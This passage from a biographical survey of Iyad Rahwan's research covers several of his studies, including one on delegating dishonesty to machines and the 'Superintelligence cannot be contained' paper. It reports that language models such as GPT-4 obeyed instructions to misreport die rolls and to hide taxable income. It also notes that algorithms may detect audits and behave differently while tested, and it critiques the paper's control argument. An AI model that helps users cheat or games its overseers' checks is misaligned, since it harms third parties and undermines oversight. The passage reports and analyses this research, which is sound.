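The centre's "Blurry Faces" project is about filters that change how other people look to us. It began during the pandemic, when Rahwan invited Nils Köbis, a researcher at his centre, and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, from the Center for Adaptive Rationality at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, to a video call. The two described the project's origins in the institute's *New Technologies Have the Potential to Permanently Change the Fabric of Society*. They took the idea from "Arkangel", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which an implant blurs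 distressing sights for a child. Augmented-reality glasses might one day let adults blur anyone they meet.

In *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions* (2023), Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tested this in three experiments with about 200 people each. In one game, participants divided $2 between themselves and a partner. In another, they divided $2 between a partner and the World Food Programme, to see whether blurring also made people more impartial.

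| Experiment | How participants saw their partners | Effect of blurring on the partner's share in the first game | Effect on the charity's share in the second game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Photographs, either all clear or all blurred | 14 cents less | No clear effect |
| 2 | Photographs, some clear and some blurred | 29 cents less | 20 cents more |
| 3 | 30-second video calls, some clear and some blurred | 17 cents less | 23 cents less |

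People were consistently more selfish towards a partner whose face was blurred, by about 15% overall. The results for charity contradict one another, and Köbis and colleagues wrote that they had no convincing explanation. The experimenters decided which faces to blur, and people who chose to switch on such a filter might behave differently, especially if they did so to avoid feeling guilty.

It is not clear how well such experiments predict what people will do when the real technology arrives. Rahwan and colleagues discuss three ways in which they can fail:

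- **The participants may not behave like future users.** Blurry Faces does fairly well here, because people saw real blurred faces and divided real money. But it measured their first reactions, and people who had worn such glasses for years might react differently.
- **The technology may turn out differently.** About 20 years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to enhance their minds. Nanotechnology did not develop in that direction, so the answers predicted nothing.
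- **Society may change.** The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, made people more willing to accept care robots.

The best test would be to compare an old simulation's results with what people later did. The article's two case studies, on self-driving cars and on cooperation with software, describe how the research became relevant to later debates and policies, but they don't make this comparison. Research can influence a law without having predicted anything correctly. The surveys on self-driving cars asked people what they would buy, but by 2024 the cars had reached San Francisco as Waymo taxis. Hailing a taxi is a different choice from buying a family car, so the predictions about buyers remain untested.

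Rahwan and his co-authors recommend studying technologies that exist at least as small prototypes, and moderate effects that appear quickly. These limits should make the predictions more reliable, but they exclude many of the changes people most want to foresee. For AI, they suggest studying narrower applications instead of scenarios in which it transforms civilisation.

### Cheating through a machine

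Handing a task to an AI system is one such application. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, examined whether people cheat more when they delegate a task to a machine. The second author is Zoe Rahwan, a researcher at the Center for Adaptive Rationality. Iyad Rahwan and Bonnefon jointly supervised the work. Köbis led it and had by then also taken a post at the University of Duisburg-Essen.

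Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and had to report each one. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways:

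| Condition | What the participant did | People | Honest | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No machine | Reported each roll | 152 | about 95% | 90–98% |
| Rules | Told the machine what to report for each number on the die | 142 | about 75% | 67–81% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of examples: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | 150 | about 50% | 43–60% |
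| Goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 | about 15% | 8–19% |

The second study, with 801 people, let participants in the machine conditions choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. But honesty also fell, to 75%, when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, so deniability can't be the whole explanation.

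The gap between 50% and 15% may exaggerate how much worse the dial is than choosing training data. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person choosing at random would have been honest 14% of the time, compared with 33% for the three sets of examples. Anyone who chose the middle of the dial also counted as a partial cheat. But the effect of the dial is probably real, because the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead of these categories, and when they relabelled the dial.

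In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. They did not ask the machine to cheat more than they asked the human. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%, but many of the 975 people who acted as agents refused such requests and reported honestly, although they were paid to follow instructions.

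The fourth study used taxes instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as tax. When told to hide all the income, machines did so 61% of the time and people 26%, but both declared the full amount 35% of the time. People often compromised by declaring part of the income, which machines rarely did. The difference in obedience between machines and people was therefore smaller for taxes than for dice.

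A firm ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions, was the most effective safeguard. General reminders about fairness worked on GPT-4 but much less well on the three newer models. This is inconvenient for developers, who can't write a separate ban for every kind of cheating. These models are now old, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current ones. The results for people may last longer, since they concern the kind of instruction and not a particular model.

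The stakes were only 25 cents, but other researchers have found that cheating in the die-roll task predicts real behaviour such as fare-dodging. The experiments also give Bryson's worry some support. People cheated most when they could set a goal and leave the machine to work out how to lie, which is also when it is easiest to blame the machine. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that let users claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

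### What people learn from machines

Since the early 2020s the centre has also studied how AI changes culture, meaning the knowledge and habits that people pass on to one another. In *Machine Culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, with Rahwan as last author, set out a research programme for this work. They argued that chatbots are becoming models that people learn from, and that machines also add new things to culture, such as game strategies and scientific results.

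Researchers have looked for this influence in speech. ChatGPT's early versions used some words, such as "delve", much more often than people did. A writer can paste such a word from a chatbot without adopting it, but someone who uses it in unscripted conversation has presumably adopted it. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, with Rahwan again as last author, first found a rise in these words in academic talks on YouTube. Because speakers often script such talks, the researchers turned to podcasts. For the 2026 version of the paper, they analysed 824,634 episodes that they had screened for spontaneous speech.

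To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they combined the usage of other words that had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than estimated. The increases in education and business podcasts were about 30%, while use in sports podcasts fell slightly. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

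Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the estimate. By then many people recognised it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI had released a new free model. Words that attracted less attention, such as "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common. People may therefore adopt a chatbot's vocabulary without noticing and drop a word once it becomes embarrassing.

Podcasts can't show whether the speakers had learned the words from a chatbot or from other people, so Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 participants. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. This is good evidence that a short conversation can change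 someone's choice of words for a few minutes, but the experiment didn't test whether the effect lasts for months.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), by Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues including Rahwan, examines the spread of a strategy that people rarely find for themselves. The 1,155 participants played a game in which the best strategy required small losses at first to make large gains later. They played in successive generations, and each later generation could watch successful players from the one before. Some groups began with AI agents that had already discovered the best strategy.

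According to Max Planck Neuroscience's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), only one of the 600 people in the groups without AI found the best strategy unaided. In most of the groups that began with AI agents, people learned it and passed it on over several generations. The researchers argue that a machine's discovery will last among people if it is hard for them to find, possible for them to learn and clearly better than what they already do. They designed the game to meet all three conditions, so the experiment shows that such learning can happen but doesn't measure how often it will. A medical discovery whose benefits take decades to appear, for example, would be much harder to recognise as an improvement.

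## Public positions on AI, advisory roles and honours

### Who should set the rules

In August 2016, two months after the Moral Machine opened, Rahwan posted an essay on Medium about how the public could control algorithms that affect everyone. He revised it into a paper, *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), which a journal published in 2018.

Engineers already used the term "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which a person supervises an automatic process, as a pilot watches an autopilot. Rahwan gives this person two functions. The first is to catch mistakes, such as when a credit-scoring program rejects an adult because somebody mistyped his age. The second is to be accountable if the system does harm, which gives the person a reason to prevent it.

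Human-in-the-loop control works when everyone wants the same thing, such as a safe landing. It doesn't settle what a fleet of self-driving cars should do if a change that protects pedestrians puts passengers at greater risk. Society-in-the-loop gives the public a part in such decisions, and Rahwan describes it as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. In the political philosophy of Thomas Hobbes and his successors, a social contract is the agreement by which people accept a government's power because it lets them cooperate safely. For algorithms, people would have to agree on how to weigh competing values, such as privacy and security, and on who gains and who loses.

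| Task | Methods Rahwan suggests | A difficulty he sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State what people value | Websites such as the Moral Machine; analysis of reactions on social media | Ethicists and lawyers don't always express values in a form that engineers can use |
| Settle conflicts between groups | Mathematical rules for combining preferences; rules people would accept without knowing which group they belonged to | Harm to third parties is hard to measure, and a learning algorithm may shift it |
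| Check that the algorithm complies | Professional auditors; programs that monitor other programs | An algorithm may detect a test and behave differently during it |

An auditor might test a hiring program for discrimination by sending it invented job applications. Rahwan warns that an algorithm may pass a test but behave differently in real use, as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests but polluted more on the road. He therefore wants auditors to keep monitoring algorithms in use. He also thought they would learn little from reading the code, an idea he later made part of machine behaviour.

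The hardest of these tasks is settling conflicts, because reasonable methods can give different answers. Suppose, for illustration, that equal numbers of passengers and pedestrians face these yearly risks of death:

| Policy | Passengers | Pedestrians | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 in a million | 9 in a million | 11 |
| B | 6 in a million | 6 in a million | 12 |

Policy A causes fewer deaths. But Rahwan also cites the philosopher Derek Leben, who proposes choosing a policy as if nobody knew whether they would be a passenger or a pedestrian. Leben thinks people in that position would choose the policy with the mildest worst outcome, which here is policy B. The result of a vote would depend on how many voters mostly drive. Rahwan presents these approaches as alternatives without choosing between them, so a society would have to agree on a method before it could agree on a policy.

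He does answer a different objection, from the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in the 1920s that the public can't know enough to make policy and should only keep a check on those in power. Rahwan sees a lot of merit in this, but replies that the public also shapes moral values, and that experts who supply facts can't dictate what a society should care about. He compares society-in-the-loop to public feedback on laws, so nobody would vote on an algorithm's individual decisions.

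When he was appointed in Berlin in 2019, Rahwan told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that information technology could restrict people's freedom of action, "potentially with catastrophic consequences". He said that society should negotiate the rules for using algorithms and that "we are in the process of drawing up a new social contract".

The Moral Machine had by then shown how much moral preferences differ between countries. According to the Fondazione CRT, the Italian foundation that gave him a prize in 2025, Rahwan believes that no universal ethics for AI can exist, and that people should instead create processes through which each community can decide which values its machines reflect.

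The practical argument is more convincing than the philosophical one. Survey data can show that people disagree, but not that there is no right answer, since some of them may be mistaken. Still, nobody can program a code that everyone accepts if no such code exists, so some process is necessary. The proposal does not specify who counts as a community or what protects its minorities. A majority might well vote for cars that favour people like themselves. Rahwan says in his 2017 article that the parties must identify fundamental rights that an AI has to respect, but those rights would also need protection from the majority's vote.

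In *AI can change the world, but humans must remain 'in charge'* (The National, 2025), Rahwan compared rules for AI to seat belts and speed limits. He had also made the speed limit comparison in 2017. A limit of zero would prevent every accident but make cars useless, so regulators look for a balance and adjust it as they learn. That approach is much better suited to dangers that become apparent through many small accidents than to a disaster that happens only once.

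### Extreme risk and the containment argument

Rahwan discussed such a disaster in his October 2023 interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. He said machines might one day become more competent than people in every domain and come into conflict with them. He said these concerns "must be taken seriously" and called for careful research and a social consensus based on its findings. He gave no probability or date. He also mentioned nearer problems, including job losses, fake news and biased decisions by businesses and governments.

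He had already helped to write a theoretical paper on the subject. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, asked whether people could reliably control a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. Rahwan is the last of the six authors, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021. The authors assume, for the sake of argument, that someone has already written a perfectly reliable set of control rules in a programming language. They then argue that no program could apply such rules in every case:

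1. To contain a superintelligence, a control program must stop it whenever it would harm people and let it run whenever it would not. This requires a test that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and always says correctly whether running that program would harm people.
2. No program can decide, for every program and every input, whether it halts, which means that it finishes instead of running for ever.
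3. Take any program T. Build a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T halts.
4. A perfect test for harm, applied to the new program, would therefore reveal whether T halts. Since T can be any program, the test would do what step 2 says is impossible. So there is no perfect test for harm.
5. A superintelligence could run any program, including those built in step 3. So no control program can contain it in the sense of step 1.

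Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved step 2 in the 1930s. To see why it holds, suppose that a perfect halting test existed. Someone could then write a contrary program that reads the text of a program, uses the test to check whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, running for ever if the answer is yes and halting if it is no. Given its own text, the contrary program would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction.

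In step 3, for example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. To decide whether the new program is harmful, the test would have to work out whether such a number exists, which is a question about arithmetic unrelated to how intelligent the program is.

The proof that no perfect test exists is valid, but it rules out much less than the word "contained" suggests. Under the paper's definition, a control program fails if it ever blocks something harmless, which someone worried about a catastrophe might gladly accept.

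| Control program | Harmful programs it lets through | Harmless programs it blocks | Does the proof rule it out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | None | None | Yes |
| Blocks everything | None | All | No |
| Allows only what someone has proved safe | None, if the proof describes the world correctly | Some, perhaps most | No |

People can still check particular programs even if no method can check all possible ones. A program that adds two numbers and stops is easy to check, even if it is written in a language that can also express every program in step 3. Engineers can choose a design they know how to check and restrict what it is allowed to run, so they don't have to inspect arbitrary programs.

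An example used by Alfonseca and colleagues has since become evidence for this reply. A "busy beaver" is a very simple machine that writes the most symbols of any machine of its size that eventually halts. No program can identify busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues pointed out that even among machines with five states, there were about 40 that nobody had proved to run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains unsolvable, but people solved these cases by studying them one group at a time.

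Turing's machines also have unlimited memory. Real computers do not, so for them the obstacle is the amount of calculation rather than a strict logical impossibility. If the whole state of a computer fits into n bits, it has at most 2ⁿ different states. A fixed program that takes more than 2ⁿ steps without new input must have repeated a state, so it will never halt. In principle, then, somebody could find out whether a program halts by waiting. This is hopeless in practice because even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

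The authors anticipated the objection about restricted programs. Engineers already use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what it should, for tasks such as scheduling trains. But the authors argued that a superintelligence that could help with epidemics or climate change would need to run arbitrary programs and take in the state of the whole world, which existing methods can't handle. They may be right, but this claim about how useful a restricted system could be doesn't follow from the proof.

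They also accepted that people run billions of programs that nobody has proved safe. Nobody can prove that a phone app will never set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day and this has not happened. They doubted that this confidence should extend to a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it rests on how powerful such a machine would be, since the theorem applies just as much to a phone app. The paper is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a universal safety checker, but it hardly justifies giving up on making particular systems safe.

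### Looking back on the scaling era

Rahwan gave his most recent views as a panel member for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which a panel of researchers reports every five years. The 2026 report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November. The panel worked across several time zones and made the most progress at a writing workshop that Michael Wooldridge organised in Oxford early in the year. Rahwan discussed the report in *AI has become a major force shaping our world*, a Max Planck Society interview that Humanistischer Pressedienst also published in German as *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden*.

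He said that the 2021 panel had been very positive about AI's potential but failed to foresee the "ChatGPT moment", when AI became a mainstream subject. He attributed the experts' underestimates partly to the surprising power of scaling. Larger networks, more data and longer training were enough to produce new abilities, without the new scientific ideas that researchers had thought smarter machines would require.

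This is probably part of the explanation, but researchers at OpenAI had published their scaling laws in January 2020, more than a year before the 2021 report. The panel could have known about them and still doubted that the trend would continue. Scaling is also a better explanation for the models' improvement than for the sudden growth in their use, which happened partly because anyone could type a question into a free website.

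Rahwan repeated his 2019 argument that AI needs behavioural scientists, with newer examples. Computer scientists built the technology, he said, but don't necessarily have the concepts and tools to study job interviews conducted with AI or romantic relationships with chatbots. He also thinks people may be underestimating how much AI will change culture. Writing, television and the Internet each changed how people store knowledge and pass it on. People can now talk to systems that can draw on much of that knowledge and add to it, and he said the effects, even on our ability to forget, remained to be seen.

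The interview also covered the growing concentration of AI power. In 2017 Rahwan had written that algorithms can rule over important parts of people's lives whether or not a government operates them. If a few companies control the most capable systems, the public has few ways to hold those companies to account. The public has had little say in AI's development, according to the panel's findings as listed by Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. Rahwan had proposed society-in-the-loop ten years earlier to give the public a say.

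He urged Europe to use its "Sputnik moment", a reference to 1957, when the first Soviet satellite shocked the United States into spending far more on science and technology. In his 2023 interview he had already compared German science with its rivals abroad. He praised Germany's generous research funding and public trust in science, but thought the country needed more private donors and should do more to promote its institutions to talented people elsewhere.

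Despite his warnings, Rahwan remains optimistic that AI can speed up scientific discovery. In 2023 he also hoped it would improve health care and provide good personal tutors for children living in poverty. By then he was using chatbots a great deal. Before submitting a paper, he would ask one to act as a very sceptical reader and point out the weaknesses in his argument.

### Cartoons and paintings

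Some of Rahwan's views on AI appear in his art. His cartoons show people's dealings with machines ending absurdly. He then asks whether the same thing could really happen, which sometimes gives him an idea for a research project. One cartoon in the containment paper, apparently his own, is about a problem with using one AI to check another. The people in charge of AI number 4 will "just have to take its word for it!" because they can't build anything more powerful.

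Rahwan's oil paintings are about the feelings machines evoke, which he told his institute in 2023 can include fear, fascination or empathy. He said people will feel more empathy for machines as they get better at displaying emotions. By giving machines a face, he wants viewers to ask whether they should form relationships with them or be careful. His website, *Human × Machine*, lists Ars Electronica, the Science Museum in London and the Cooper Hewitt design museum among the institutions that have featured his artistic and scientific work.

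### Prizes and posts

Rahwan's main prize is the Lagrange Prize – CRT Foundation, which he received in Turin in October 2025 for his research on how people and AI influence each other. The Fondazione CRT funds the prize and awards it with the ISI Foundation, a research institute in Turin. The funder and Rahwan's own institute, neither of them neutral, call it the highest international distinction in the study of complex systems. The earlier winners are a better guide to its standing. They include the physicist Giorgio Parisi, who won it in 2009, twelve years before his Nobel Prize, and Iain Couzin, the biologist whose work helped to inspire machine behaviour.

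In *Lagrange Prize* (2025), published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan said that many past winners were his "personal academic heroes" and had inspired him to enter computational social science more than 15 years earlier. That fits his 2010 research statement, in which he turned from rational argument to social influence. He also said he accepted the prize on behalf of his students and other members of his lab.

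| Date | Honour or post | What it recognises or involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| During his MIT years | AT&T Career Development Professor | A named chair that MIT gives to faculty early in their careers |
| 2023 | *Tagesspiegel* list | The Berlin newspaper named him one of the city's 100 most influential scientists |
| By 2023 | Honorary professor, Technical University of Berlin | Electrical engineering and computer science |
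| 2025 | Lagrange Prize – CRT Foundation | Research on the interaction between people and AI |
| 2025 | Adviser, United Nations Development Programme | AI for human development |
| 2025 to 2026 | Member, World Economic Forum council | Human capital development, meaning people's skills and education |
| No date listed | Member, Dubai Future Council on Artificial Intelligence | Advises the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI |
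| No date listed | Advisory board, *MIT Technology Review* | The magazine's Arabic edition |

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development also lists him as a life member of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and of the Association for Computing Machinery. He is a senior member of the latter, a grade below Fellow.
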